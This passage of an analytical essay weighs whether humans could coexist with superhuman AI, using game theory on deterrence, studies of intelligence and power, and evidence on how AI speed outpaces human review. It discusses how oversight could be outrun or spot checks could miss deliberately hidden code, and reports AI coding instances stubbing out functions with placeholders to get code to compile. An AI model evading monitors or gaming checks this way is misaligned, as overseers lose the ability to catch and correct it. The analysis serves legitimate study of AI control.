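Hume's account faces a serious objection as a theory of what is right, because it seems to leave infants and severely disabled people without any claim to justice. To judge the coexistence argument, we can set that dispute aside and treat the passage as a prediction about behaviour, though the prediction has exceptions. Most parents look after babies who could never punish them, so kindness can be enough to protect the weak. But babies also have relatives, neighbours and courts to defend them, which Hume's creatures lack.

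### Dependence, death, punishment and empathy

People also need one another's work. A ruler needs farmers and soldiers, and a surgeon needs nurses and electricians. Even a selfish person therefore has a reason to keep others alive and reasonably willing to work, which may help explain why conquerors have more often subdued people than exterminated them.

Dependence is poor protection against enslavement, however, because slave owners depend on the people they enslave. It does not always prevent killing either. The UN Statistics Division estimates that partners or other family members killed almost 60 percent of the women who died by homicide in 2024, compared with 11 percent of the men. Many of these killers must have shared a home, money or children with their victims.

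Every human also dies, so no tyrant has ever ruled for two hundred years. Alexander the Great conquered an empire from Greece to India, but he died at 32 and his generals divided it among themselves. Death limits organisations less than it limits individuals, though. Spanish rule in Mexico lasted nearly three centuries after Cortés died.

Even peaceful societies rely partly on punishment, which gives people another reason to behave. About 11.6 million people worldwide were in detention in 2024, or 145 per 100,000 people, according to the UN Statistics Division. Nearly a third had not been sentenced. More imprisonment does not reliably mean less violence. Latin America and the Caribbean had the highest rates of both homicide and imprisonment, presumably in part because more crime leads to more arrests.

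Empathy protects people in cases that these other protections miss. Most people would not kill a lonely stranger even if they were sure of getting away with it. The stranger may be weak, useless to them and unlikely ever to meet them again, so empathy and the moral habits that grow from it are nearly all that stops them.

### When betrayal does not pay

Game theorists use the repeated prisoner's dilemma to work out when selfish parties will keep the peace. Two parties meet again and again. Each time, both choose whether to cooperate or to betray, without knowing what the other has chosen. One common set of payoffs is:

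- If both cooperate, each gets R = 3.
- If both betray, each gets P = 1.
- If only one betrays, the betrayer gets T = 5 and the other gets 0.

In a single meeting, betrayal gives the higher payoff whatever the other party does: 5 rather than 3 if the other cooperates, and 1 rather than 0 if the other betrays. Repeated meetings can change this. Let δ, a number between 0 and 1, be the weight each party gives to a payoff at the next meeting relative to the same payoff now. This weight reflects both the party's patience and the chance that there will be another meeting.

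Suppose that each party cooperates until the other betrays, and then retaliates by betraying forever. Someone who always cooperates gets 3 at every meeting, which is worth R / (1 − δ) in total. Someone who betrays gets 5 once and 1 ever after, which is worth T + δP / (1 − δ). Cooperation is at least as good if

R / (1 − δ) ≥ T + δP / (1 − δ),

which simplifies to

δ ≥ (T − R) / (T − P) = 2/4 = 0.5.

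Two entirely selfish parties can therefore live in peace without empathy if each cares at least half as much about the next meeting as about this one.

So far the victim always finds out. Now suppose that the victim detects a betrayal only with probability q, and that otherwise cooperation continues as if nothing had happened. The betrayer gains T − R = 2 immediately. With probability q, the betrayer then loses R − P = 2 at every later meeting, a loss worth δ(R − P) / (1 − δ) today. Betrayal does not pay if the expected loss is at least as large as the gain, which requires

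q ≥ (T − R)(1 − δ) / (δ(R − P)).

| Weight on the future (δ) | Lowest chance of detection that keeps the peace (q) |
|---|---|
| 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 0.60 | 0.67 |
| 0.75 | 0.33 |
| 0.90 | 0.11 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 |

At δ = 0.9, catching one betrayal in nine is enough to deter it. This may be why villages and trading networks could keep order long before there were police. People who expected to deal with one another for decades had a lot to lose if they were caught, even if most betrayals went undetected.

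The formula also assumes that the victim can retaliate. Let X be what the betrayer gets at each meeting after the victim has detected the betrayal. With permanent retaliation X was P, or 1, and the general condition is

qδ(R − X) / (1 − δ) ≥ T − R.

If the weaker side cannot punish, the stronger side does at least as well after detection as it did under cooperation, so X is at least 3 and may be as high as 5. The left side of the condition is then zero or negative, while the right side is 2, so no value of q satisfies it, not even q = 1. Like Hume's creatures, the weaker side could see every betrayal as it happened and still be unable to make betrayal unprofitable.

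The weaker side does not need to match the stronger side's power, however. At δ = 0.9 and with certain detection, the condition holds as long as retaliation lowers the betrayer's payoff by at least about 0.22 at each meeting, a small part of the 3 that cooperation brings. A persistent strike, boycott or rebellion might do that much. This is perhaps the most encouraging result for supporters of the coexistence argument, since it means peace can survive a large inequality if the weaker side can keep retaliating.

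Cortés's treaties fit the model quite well. While Tenochtitlan stood, he had good reason to keep his word to the Tlaxcalans, because he would have lost the war without them. After the city fell, he needed them less and they could do him less harm, and the Spaniards broke their promises. Pizarro's ambush was different, because his first meeting with the emperor decided who would have power at all later ones. When a betrayal kills or captures the victim, only others can retaliate.

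The model is simplified, with only two parties, fixed payoffs and no mistakes. Permanent retaliation would be a disastrous policy between neighbours who sometimes misunderstand each other. Meeting the model's conditions also makes peace possible but not certain. If each side expects the other to betray it, both will betray at every meeting, however patient they are. Many wars have broken out between countries that would both have been better off at peace.

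### A checklist of the conditions for peace

Peace among humans has depended on the following conditions, though rarely on all of them at once. A strong condition can make up for a weak one, as when courts protect someone who could never fight back.

- Each party can seriously hurt any other, alone or with allies, however strong or clever the other is.
- People notice a good share of betrayals and can tell who committed them.
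- The victim, or somebody acting for the victim, can make the betrayer worse off than cooperation would have.
- The parties expect to meet again and care about what will happen then.
- The stronger party needs the weaker party's work or goodwill and cannot easily replace it.
- Everybody ages and dies, so no individual can hold power indefinitely.
- A common power punishes violence, and others are able to restrain that power.
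- Most people have enough empathy to spare those who cannot defend themselves.

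## How much power intelligence gives one human over others

If the cleverest people could reliably outwit everybody around them, nobody else could hurt them, and the first condition on that list would fail. Grace gives several reasons to think that intelligence brings only modest advantages. She reports that people with an IQ of 130, higher than about 98 percent of the population, earn very roughly $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than people with the average IQ of 100. Elected representatives are only somewhat cleverer than the public. Mensa, a society for people with very high IQs, is not a major force in the world. Scientists and engineers, who use their intelligence to make decisions, become rich and famous less often than actors and comedians, who use theirs to impress an audience.

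Some of this is only Grace's impression, as she acknowledges, and income is not the same as power. Swedish military records offer a better test.

### Conscripts who became politicians and chief executives

Sweden used to test nearly every young man for military service at about age 18. The men took a written test of reasoning, vocabulary, spatial ability and technical understanding, which the army scored from 1 to 9. Psychologists also interviewed them and rated qualities such as maturity, energy and emotional stability. Because the men took the tests before they had careers, researchers can compare their scores with the positions they reached decades later.

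Dal Bó, Finan and colleagues (2017), in *Who Becomes a Politician?*, linked the scores of men born between 1951 and 1980 to election records. Mayors scored 0.68 standard deviations above the average man on the written test, and members of parliament 0.84 above. A standard deviation is the usual measure of spread, and equals 15 points of IQ, so these scores correspond to IQs of about 110 and 113. The average man scored about 5 on both the written test and the psychologists' leadership rating. In 2011 the averages for some prominent groups were:

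| Group | Written test | Leadership rating |
|---|---|---|
| Municipal councillors | 5.9 | 5.8 |
| Mayors | 6.2 | 6.4 |
| Members of parliament | 6.4 | 6.6 |
| Chief executives (250 or more employees) | 6.7 | 6.8 |
| Lawyers and judges | 6.8 | 6.5 |
| Academic economists | 7.0 | 5.9 |
| Doctors | 7.4 | 6.5 |

Doctors had the highest test scores, but they run neither the country nor its largest companies.

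A small difference in average scores can still mean a large difference in the odds of entering parliament. Suppose that the scores of members of parliament and of all men follow bell curves of equal width, and that the members' average is 0.84 standard deviations higher. Then a man with an IQ of 130, two standard deviations above average, is about 5.4 times (e^(0.84 × 2)) as likely to enter parliament as a man with an IQ of 100. But the Swedish parliament has only 349 seats, so very few men with an IQ of 130 ever sit in it.

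Family advantage does not explain most of the politicians' higher scores. The gap between elected politicians and their own brothers was 70 percent as large as the gap between politicians and men in general, and councillors' fathers had earned about as much as other men their age. This is some evidence against Grace's doubt that intelligence eventually outweighs money and allies. In Sweden, some clever people overtook others who had started with more, although they did so under laws that let anybody stand for election.

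In *Are CEOs born leaders?*, Adams, Keloharju and Knüpfer used the same military tests to study 1.3 million men, about 26,000 of whom later ran companies. The median chief executive of a large company had scored higher than 83 percent of men on the written intelligence test and higher than 92 percent on the psychologists' rating, and was taller than 74 percent. When the researchers combined the three traits to predict who would become a chief executive, the psychologists' rating got 58 percent of the weight, intelligence 31 percent and height 12 percent. At those weights, an extra centimetre of height counted nearly as much as an extra IQ point.

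The median chief executive of a large company scored higher on the combined measure than 95 percent of men. Yet for each such chief executive, more than 100 lower-level managers had scored higher still. The three traits explained only about a tenth of the chief executives' pay premium. These executives earned about 12 times as much as the rest of the population, and still 9.7 times as much after Adams and colleagues allowed for the traits. Luck, ambition, contacts and abilities that the army never tested could explain much of the rest.

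Neither study is much evidence about genius, since the army's top score covered everyone with an IQ above about 126. One reader of Grace's essay suspected that very high earners have more intelligence than researchers usually measure. If so, most of the best-paid people should at least have top scores. Two studies of pay allow a rough check.

*The plateauing of cognitive ability among top earners* (Keuschnigg, van de Rijt and Bol, 2023) found that average ability among 59,000 Swedish men rose with pay up to about €60,000 a year, then levelled off at one standard deviation above the mean. The top 1 percent of earners scored slightly worse than those just below them. *On the Shape of the Ability-Earnings Relation* (Terviö, 2023), a preliminary draft, found no such plateau among Finnish conscripts. The link between ability and earnings became steeper near the top, and Terviö could not explain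 why the countries differed. Even in Finland, only 29 percent of the top 1 percent of earners had the highest score on the army's test.

### Leaders who seem too clever

A leader who is much cleverer than their followers may be at a disadvantage. In 1985 the psychologist Dean Keith Simonton proposed a theory of how large the gap should be. He assumed that people defer to someone cleverer than themselves as long as they can understand that person, which they can do across a gap of about one standard deviation in intelligence. He also treated anyone cleverer than the leader as a potential critic.

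Suppose that intelligence in the group follows a bell curve and that the leader is z standard deviations above its average. Let Φ(z) be the share of the group below the leader. The share who are less clever than the leader but can still follow is Φ(z) − Φ(z − 1), and the share of potential critics is 1 − Φ(z). Subtracting the critics from the followers gives

2Φ(z) − Φ(z − 1) − 1,

which is highest at z = ½ + ln 2, or about 1.2. The ideal leader is therefore about 18 IQ points above the group's average. Office workers with an average IQ of 106 would do best with a boss at 124.

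In *Can Super Smart Leaders Suffer From Too Much of a Good Thing?*, Antonakis, House and Simonton (2017) tested this prediction on middle managers in multinational companies. They collected ratings of 379 managers from about 2,900 subordinates, colleagues and superiors, and had IQ scores for 171 of the managers. On most measures of good leadership, ratings rose with IQ up to about 120 and then fell.

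The sample is small, and the ratings measure how the people around the managers saw them, which can differ from how well the managers did their jobs. For example, Antonakis and colleagues mention research suggesting that the most brilliant American presidents performed better in office but won their elections by narrower margins.

The theory also assumes that leaders do not simplify what they say, because clever listeners might then find them unsophisticated and others might find them condescending. A leader could avoid this problem by talking to each person privately at the right level. Few human leaders have time for that, but an AI system that already talks to people one at a time might be able to do it.

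### Too narrow a range

All these studies compare humans with other humans, and critics of the coexistence argument reply that humans are too alike for us to learn much from such comparisons. Height may barely predict who scores most among professional basketball players, for example, but only because short people seldom become professionals. This is called range restriction, where a correlation weakens because only a narrow part of a trait's range is observed.

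Let ρ be the correlation between intelligence and power across all minds, and let u be the standard deviation of intelligence among humans as a fraction of its standard deviation among all minds. Choose units in which intelligence and power each have a standard deviation of 1 across all minds. If the relation is a straight line, power equals ρ times intelligence plus the effect of everything else, which has a variance of 1 − ρ². Among humans, intelligence has a variance of only u², so it contributes ρ²u² to the variance in power. Everything else contributes as much as before. The correlation among humans is therefore

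r = ρu / √(1 − ρ² + ρ²u²).

If ρ is 0.9 and humans span a tenth of the full spread (u = 0.1), r is 0.09 / √0.1981, or about 0.2. Intelligence would then account for 81 percent of the variation in power among all minds but only 4 percent among humans, so someone who studied only humans would think intelligence hardly mattered.

The formula can also be turned around. Among Swedish men, Dal Bó and colleagues found a correlation of 0.17 between test scores and earnings, after allowing for age, education, place and type of work. If earnings are a fair measure of power, the correlation across all minds depends on the value of u:

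| Human spread as a fraction of the full spread (u) | Implied correlation across all minds (ρ) |
|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0.17 |
| 0.50 | 0.33 |
| 0.25 | 0.57 |
| 0.10 | 0.87 |

Nobody knows what u is, because there is no agreed list of all minds. A critic can make u as small as they like by imagining more minds at the far end of the scale. Range restriction therefore weakens the human evidence that intelligence gives little power, but it is not evidence that intelligence gives a lot of power.

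Grace's supporters can also answer that a narrow range weakens the correlation but does not change the slope of a straight line, so each extra point of intelligence still brings the same amount of extra power. Suppose that someone with an IQ of 100 earns $50,000 a year and someone with an IQ of 130 earns $62,500, a difference near the middle of Grace's range. If the line stays straight, a mind 1,000 points above average would earn about $467,000 a year, which is a high salary but far too little to dominate the world.

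The critics can answer that income may not keep rising in a straight line with IQ. If each additional 30 points raised income by a quarter of its new level, a mind with an IQ of 1,100 would earn about $85 million a year. At an IQ of 145, the two rules predict nearly the same income, $68,750 and about $69,900, so it would be hard to tell from human data which is right. But an IQ of 1,100 has no clear meaning, because the scale ranks people against other people.

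The dispute is therefore about how far a pattern found among humans holds for intelligence beyond the human range, so better surveys of humans would do little to settle it.

### Grace's chess ratings

Grace anticipates the objection that humans are nearly identical in ability, and replies that the human range is often wide compared with the range below it. In chess, for example, she puts the difference between the best and worst human players at about 2,000 points on the Elo scale, which rates players by their results. For the difference between an amateur and someone who moves at random, she relies on guesses from a chess forum, which range from 400 to 2,800 points. Based on those numbers, humans cover 42 to 83 percent of the distance from random play to the world champion.

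Under the Elo formula, a chess player rated 2,000 points below an opponent has an expected score of 1 / (1 + 10^(2000/400)) per game, or about one point in 100,000 games. Computers took decades to cross this range. They reached amateur level in the 1950s, when AI research was just beginning, and the level of the world champion in 1997.

This is a good reply to the claim that all humans are about equally capable, but it is less effective against range restriction. Much of the difference between a beginner and a grandmaster comes from thousands of hours of practice, so chess ratings exaggerate how much people differ in intelligence. The comparison is also with the range below humans, while an argument about superintelligence depends on the range above them. Chess programs kept improving after 1997, and no human can now expect to win a match against the best ones.

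Some tasks leave more room than others to outperform the best humans. Nobody can play noughts and crosses better than a careful adult, and Grace doubts that an AI could forecast the weather much further ahead than people do, because the weather is chaotic. She expects more room in competitive tasks, where being a little better than one's opponent always helps, and she guesses that there is a lot of room overall. Contests for power are competitive in this way. But superiority at a competitive task can be too narrow to give power over people, as it is for the chess programs that beat every grandmaster.

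### Two meanings of "intelligence"

People also mean different things by "intelligence". Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who warned in a 2025 book that superintelligence would kill everyone, accept that nerds do not run the world. In *Isn't intelligence overrated?*, on the If Anyone Builds It website, they define intelligence as what separates humans from mice, not what separates nerds from jocks. They point out that charisma comes from the brain, as engineering skill does. By their definition, an artificial intelligence would be good at persuading a crowd as well as at solving equations.

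A broad definition of intelligence can conflate it with power. In *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, Patel (2026), a podcast host, recalls telling someone that intelligence is the ability to achieve one's goals across a wide range of domains. The other person asked whether Donald Trump was then the most intelligent person in the world, followed by Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin. Patel realised that he had more or less defined intelligence as power, which would make Stalin the most intelligent person who ever lived. If intelligence instead means skill with abstract ideas, the most powerful people are not the most intelligent.

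Patel thinks that power comes mainly from having the authority and trust to get many people to cooperate. Trump is powerful because his authority comes from the American government, which hundreds of millions of people consider legitimate. Current AI systems improve by training on particular valuable tasks such as coding, and Patel does not think skill at these tasks is strongly tied to power. He accepts, however, that a digital mind could have a politician's skills and drives.

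His readers raised good objections. One asked whether somebody with an IQ of 70 could become president. If not, intelligence matters a good deal, even though other traits matter too. Another, replying to Patel on the Effective Altruism Forum, argued that an AI could combine a great physicist's grasp of abstract ideas with Trump's feel for people. Humans rarely have both, so history offers few examples of what the combination can do.

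The Swedish research on chief executives is a small test of the broader definition of intelligence, because the psychologists' rating covered some of what Yudkowsky and Soares would include. Adding the rating improved predictions of who would run a company. But there were still far more suitable men than large companies to run, so many able men never ran one.

Either definition is usable, but switching between them leads to mistakes on both sides. Brilliance in mathematics shows that an AI is intelligent in the narrow sense, but does not show that it could outmanoeuvre every politician. The fact that physicists do not run the world is weak evidence about a mind that is better than people at everything, including politics.

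### Elephants, gnats and Stone Age geniuses

If intelligence is what separates humans from mice, the comparison should include other species. Grace points out that elephants are much cleverer than gnats but do not rule them, and do not obviously have more control over the environment. This is a fair counterexample to the claim that the cleverer species always takes control. It is weaker evidence about what happens when two species want the same land or food, because elephants and gnats have little to fight over. Humans and elephants do compete for land, and the future of elephants now depends largely on human decisions.

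Grace argues that humans became so powerful because they share discoveries and accumulate them over generations. She imagines Alice, a Stone Age genius who may struggle all day to get a pot of water, and Bob, an average person in the United States today who can order drinks from across the oceans. Much of Bob's power came from intelligence, but mostly that of the people who lived between Alice's time and his. He also benefits from banks, the internet and other systems that help strangers cooperate. Geniuses alive today live much as other people do.

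Grace says she has not read the book usually cited for this account, but she does not see how the account could be false. Patel, following the economist Garett Jones, similarly says that a person's IQ is only modestly correlated with their income, while a nation's average IQ is strongly correlated with how well the nation does. Richard Trevithick, who invented the high-pressure steam engine, died in poverty, but Britain grew powerful partly because it had many people like him. The correlation between nations is weaker evidence than it looks, since rich countries can also afford the schools and health care that raise test scores.

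If Grace is right, comparing a single clever machine with the whole of humanity is a mistake. About 100,000 people worked for several years on the Manhattan Project to build the first atomic bombs, even with the help of John von Neumann, an exceptionally gifted mathematician. We should not expect an AI somewhat cleverer than one person to outdo an entire weapons programme. Even an AI twice as clever as any human would get a larger share of the technology that everybody else can buy, rather than technology twice as good.

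Some achievements do not add up in this way. Grace imagines mathematics problems graded by difficulty, where several people can solve level 9 problems but nobody can solve a level 10 problem. Humanity as a whole then cannot solve one either. The first AI to do so would be only slightly better than the best human, but it would surpass all humans combined. Problems that depend on a single insight may be like this, but building a bomb is different because it requires factories and thousands of workers.

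AI could be harmful even if people get much of their power from culture. Unlike Alice, who had no library, an AI can learn from much of what people have written down. Grace's best guess is that AI systems will draw on human knowledge, and coordinate with one another, more easily than people do. If so, they may be better able to compete with humans than their individual intelligence suggests. But they may still lack knowledge that people pick up by living and working together, and people can refuse them jobs, money and positions of authority.

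Culture also affects how quickly a machine slightly cleverer than humans might become far more powerful than them. Grace doubts that another small improvement in intelligence would have as dramatic an effect as the one that separated humans from other apes. Some people expect it to, because human brains differ only a little from those of other apes, yet humans are vastly more powerful. But if that small difference mattered mainly because it let people communicate and accumulate knowledge, an AI that has already learned from human writing may have most of that benefit. A further improvement might then be useful without causing a second leap of the same size.

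### AI against the human range

Where today's AI systems fall on the human scale depends on the skill. In chess they passed the best human long ago. If the claimed proof of the Riemann hypothesis is correct, it will be close to Grace's level 10, although a human mathematician took part. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 showed practical skill. But LeCun could still point to driving as a skill that machines have not fully mastered.

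This unevenness makes it harder to apply our experience with humans to AI. People who can prove difficult theorems can usually also learn to drive, shop and hold a conversation, so one ability is a fair guide to the others. It is a much poorer guide in AI, because a system may be above the human range in mathematics and below it in some everyday skill. Its average ability would then be a poor measure of how dangerous it is.

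AI can also make people more capable. Grace notes that an AI agent making art in late 2022 would have been much faster than a human artist of 2015, but perhaps hardly faster than a human artist of 2022 with the latest software. For large and important tasks, she thinks the gap between an AI agent and a person with equally good tools could stay small. A commenter replied that if AI is better than a human, two AI systems working together will outperform a human working with one AI system. Who is right probably depends on whether the human still contributes something, such as knowledge of what the employer wants.

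Trust may matter more. People do not understand AI systems well enough to be sure of their values, so Grace expects employers to prefer humans with good tools for some sensitive work, even when an AI would do it equally well. If Patel is right that power depends on trust and authority, AI has a serious disadvantage that it could not overcome by getting better at mathematics.

An AI that was very good at persuasion might overcome the disadvantage of having no property or votes. Grace imagines a future in which AI systems in this position speak so movingly about their own suffering that people are constantly at risk of handing them power. People mainly refrain because they know the systems want power for pointless ends.

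## What changes when a mind runs faster than its overseers

People can stop a betrayal only if they notice it while there is still time to act. An embezzler has to invent each false invoice, and an auditor can usually read one faster than the embezzler can invent it. Coup plotters need weeks of meetings, during which one of them may talk or a neighbour may notice the visitors. These safeguards work because all humans think at roughly the same speed, and they would protect nobody against plotters who could do a month's thinking in an afternoon.

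### The pace that humans share

All human brains use the same kinds of cells. According to *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, from If Anyone Builds It, even the fastest neurons fire only about a hundred times a second. Speech also conveys information at a similar rate across languages, because languages with more syllables per second carry less information in each syllable. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) cites an estimate of about 39 bits per second across 17 languages, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question with equally likely answers. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) describes a survey by Zheng and Meister, who found that typing, movement, perception and memory all run at around 10 bits per second.

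Other researchers dispute the second estimate because they think the limit applies to deliberate thought but not to the unconscious control of movement. Plotting and supervising are both deliberate, so the objection makes little difference here. Individuals also vary, and a clever person may solve in a minute a problem that takes someone else all day, but nobody can read a large company's entire correspondence in a morning.

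This shared pace may once have prevented a nuclear war. In October 1962, American warships dropped small depth charges to force a Soviet submarine to the surface. The submarine carried a nuclear torpedo, and its captain and political officer both agreed to fire it. Vasili Arkhipov, the commander of the flotilla, happened to be on board and persuaded the captain to wait for orders from Moscow. He had time to intervene because deciding to fire took about as long as arguing against it. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) recounts this incident and also warns of automated warfare in which accidents escalate before any human can intervene.

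### Bostrom's fast mind

In his book *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the name "speed superintelligence" to a system that can do what a human mind can do, but much faster. His simplest example is an emulation, a detailed simulation of a human brain on fast hardware. Milan (2024), in *On the potential of superfast minds*, quotes the passage. At 10,000 times human speed, the emulation could read a book in a few seconds and write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. If a friend dropped a teacup, the emulation would watch it drift towards the carpet for hours. (From a height of one metre, it would actually be about an hour and a quarter.)

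The example is a good test of the coexistence argument because the emulation could have an ordinary person's character and wishes. Even if it were no more ambitious or callous than the people around it, those people could no longer keep up with what it was doing.

It is less clear how fast real systems could become. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading group's summary of Bostrom's chapter, says digital components would be ten million times faster than neurons. That ratio is a poor guide to the speed of thought, because a language model performs an enormous number of operations for every word it produces.

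Records of actual work are more useful. Jarred Sumner (2026), in *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, describes a project in which up to about 64 instances of Claude worked for eleven days. They took in 5.9 billion tokens, not counting text that the system had already processed and stored, and produced 690 million. A token is a word or part of a word. If all 64 instances ran the whole time, and a token is about three quarters of an English word, their average speeds can be set beside rough averages for people:

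| Activity | Words per minute |
|---|---|
| Person typing | 50 |
| Person speaking | 150 |
| Person reading | 240 |
| One instance writing | 510 |
| One instance reading | 4,400 |

By this estimate, each instance wrote about ten times as fast as a person types and read about 18 times as fast as a person reads. The conversion into words is rough because most of the text was code. The instances must have been faster than this while active, since they often had to wait and fewer than 64 were running part of the time.

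### A day at fifty times human speed

Suppose a system works 50 times as fast as a person. During an overseer's eight-hour day, it does 400 hours of work, or ten working weeks. While the overseer is in a one-hour meeting, it does 50 hours of work. If the overseer goes home at five on Friday and returns at nine on Monday, the system has done 3,200 hours of work, or 80 working weeks.

Checking work usually takes less time than doing it. If the overseer can check work ten times as fast as a person could do it, she can get through 80 of the day's 400 hours of work, or a fifth. Checking a random fifth might be enough to deter the system, since a one-in-nine chance of detection was enough to keep patient parties cooperating in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. But deterrence also requires that somebody can still punish the system afterwards. A plot that would take a person four weeks would take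 this system a little over three hours, so it might be finished before the overseer started checking.

Organisations react even more slowly than individuals. *Superintelligence 5* gives the example of someone stealing chewing gum from a Target store. An employee can react at once, but only because the company worked out its procedures earlier, perhaps over months or years. A fast system could do something for which no procedure existed, and the organisation would have to work out a response while the system kept acting.

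### When the world sets the pace

Supporters of the coexistence argument can reply that thinking is only part of most tasks. A mind that runs 50 times faster still has to wait for experiments to finish, deliveries to arrive, and other people to answer messages.

Let p be the share of a task's time that a person would spend thinking, and let s be the speed-up. If the task takes a person one unit of time, the thinking shrinks from p to p/s, while the remaining 1 − p stays the same. The whole task therefore goes faster by a factor of

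1 / ((1 − p) + p/s).

Computer scientists know this formula as Amdahl's law. It gives these results:

| Share of thinking (p) | s = 10 | s = 50 | s = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| 0.50 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 0.95 | 6.9 | 14 | 20 |
| 0.99 | 9.2 | 34 | 99 |

A mind running at 50 times human speed would still take about five weeks to carry out a plan that takes people ten, if half of the work is thinking. That leaves plenty of time for somebody to notice. If 95 percent of the work is thinking, the plan would take about three and a half working days. Even Bostrom's emulation would still need about five weeks for the first plan, because faster thinking can't speed up a task by more than a factor of 1 / (1 − p), where p is the share of the task that is thinking.

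This reply is good, but p is not fixed. A fast mind could replace some experiments with simulations and work on other things while it waited. It could also choose between plans, and a system that wanted to avoid attention would have reason to prefer plans with few deliveries and few people to consult.

The danger from speed therefore depends on the kind of harm:

- Attacks on software are mostly thinking. The attacker has to find a weakness, write a program to exploit it and work through the victim's network, all on computers.
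- Persuasion is mostly thinking for the persuader, though the listener still reads at human speed and may take days to be won over.
- Building weapons, running factories and occupying territory mostly require materials and labour, so faster thinking saves less time.

Some harms combine fast and slow steps. In 2022, researchers altered an AI system for finding medicines so that it looked for poisonous molecules instead. Hendrycks and colleagues report that it produced 40,000 candidate chemical weapons in six hours. Anyone who wanted to use one would still have to obtain the ingredients, make the substance and test it, which gives police and suppliers a chance to notice.

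### Half a million lines in eleven days

AI's speed should matter most in software, and Sumner's project is an unusually well-documented case. He created Bun, a toolkit for running programs written in JavaScript. Anthropic bought it in December 2025, and he now works there. Bun had 535,496 lines of code, not counting comments, in the programming language Zig. Sumner wanted to move it to Rust, a language whose compiler rejects many of the memory errors that had been making Bun crash. He thought three engineers who knew the code would need about a year. With an early version of Claude Fable 5, he did it in eleven days in May 2026.

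Sumner first spent about three hours working out translation rules with Claude, then tried them on three of the 1,448 files. For each piece of work, one instance of Claude wrote the code, two others looked for faults and another fixed them. At their peak, the instances together wrote about 1,300 lines a minute. Sumner merged the new code into the main version only after it had passed Bun's whole test suite, which contains more than a million checks. The computing would have cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's list prices.

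The translation took only about two of the eleven days, according to The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse*. Much of the rest was spent fixing some 16,000 compiler errors and then getting the tests to pass. Even instant translation would have shortened the project only from eleven days to about nine. The instances also had to wait for the computer. One slow search could freeze the disk for minutes, some tests took more than a minute each, and the computer ran out of disk space and crashed several times.

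Sumner could not have read the whole change. It added 1,009,272 lines, which would have taken him about 35 working weeks to read at five seconds a line. He read samples beside the original code, checked that the reviewing instances were catching real discrepancies, and made sure the tests were running. When something went wrong, he changed the instructions that produced the code instead of correcting the code by hand. For example, after he asked for code that would compile, instances began replacing troublesome functions with empty placeholders and writing long comments to justify their workarounds. Sumner told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation, and the problem stopped within hours.

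Liu (2026) objects that no human has read the whole codebase and that tests check only known behaviour on known paths. The results partly support him. Sumner lists 19 faults that the rewrite introduced, all since fixed. One came from an instruction that ran in the developer version but was missing from the user version. But the rewrite also fixed 128 bugs and seems to work in daily use. Willison (2026) found the names of 563 Rust files in his copy of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, which runs on Bun.

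The port is good evidence that one person can direct a very fast group of AI instances towards a result that works. Anthropic says its developers moved ten code packages in a single month, so the success was not a one-off, though the company is describing its own product. But Sumner had advantages that few overseers will have. The old program showed what the new one should do, and the tests already existed. As far as anyone knows, the faults were also unintentional. Spot checks can find a fault repeated across hundreds of files, but they would probably miss a single line hidden on purpose.

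### A company that doubled its output

Most overseers are less devoted to a single project than Sumner was. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) is a study of an unnamed software company whose chief technology officer announced in June 2025 that engineers should double their output with AI within a year. The officer measured output in pull requests, which are proposed code changes that colleagues normally review before merging.

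The researchers studied 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. They compared each developer's output before and after starting to use AI, and accounted for other trends by looking at colleagues whose AI use did not change in the same months. Output per active developer rose from 21.2 pull requests a month to 44.3, a factor of 2.09. Their more cautious estimate is that AI multiplied a developer's output by 1.46. The exact effect is uncertain because developers chose when to start using the tools and how much to use them.

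Reviewers could not keep up. The company's total number of pull requests more than tripled while the number of people reviewing them rose by half, and this happened to the checks:

| Measure | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests with a written human comment | 39% | 21% |
| Pull requests with AI review | 19% | 84% |
| Pull requests merged | 91% | 85% |

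Human reviewers continued to approve about half of all pull requests without commenting, so each gave roughly twice as many of these approvals as before. The typical reviewer still commented on only about three pull requests a month.

Quality did not obviously suffer. Reverts, which undo earlier changes, fell slightly as a share of all pull requests, and developers were no more likely to follow AI-written changes with bug fixes than with new features. Perhaps much of the lost human review had caught few mistakes, or the AI reviewers caught the same ones. He and colleagues warn that these measures miss defects nobody has noticed, and that the share of reverts can fall simply because there are more pull requests. A low revert rate would be even less reassuring about deliberate sabotage, because people only revert a change after they find a problem with it.

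The most worrying thing about this case is that output had only roughly doubled, far short of a 50-fold increase, and the company was already letting nearly a third of its changes through without human review. Amdahl's law helps explain why, because once AI makes the writing fast, human approval takes up a large part of the remaining time, and a manager who wants more speed will look there first. The slow steps in Amdahl's law therefore protect people only as long as people are willing to wait for them.

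Other studies of human review are mixed. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most open-source pull requests made by people working with AI closed without explicit review. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that agents' pull requests merged faster on average than human ones, whereas the company's AI-written changes took about 20 percent longer to merge after the first human review. Agents may get easier tasks in some projects. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined 224 organisations and found that human review tended to decline as signs of automation increased. AI-assisted pull requests were typically reviewed less often than others, by about eight percentage points, but the gap disappeared when the analysis was weighted by contributor.

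### Monitors that are fast too

If humans are too slow to monitor a fast AI, another AI could do it. A monitor that also runs at 50 times human speed has as much time to notice a plot as one person has to notice another's. Sumner's project already worked somewhat like this. Each reviewing instance received the new code without the writer's reasoning, along with instructions to assume the code was wrong. One reviewer found that a plausible-looking change would release the same memory twice, which can crash a program or leave it open to attack.

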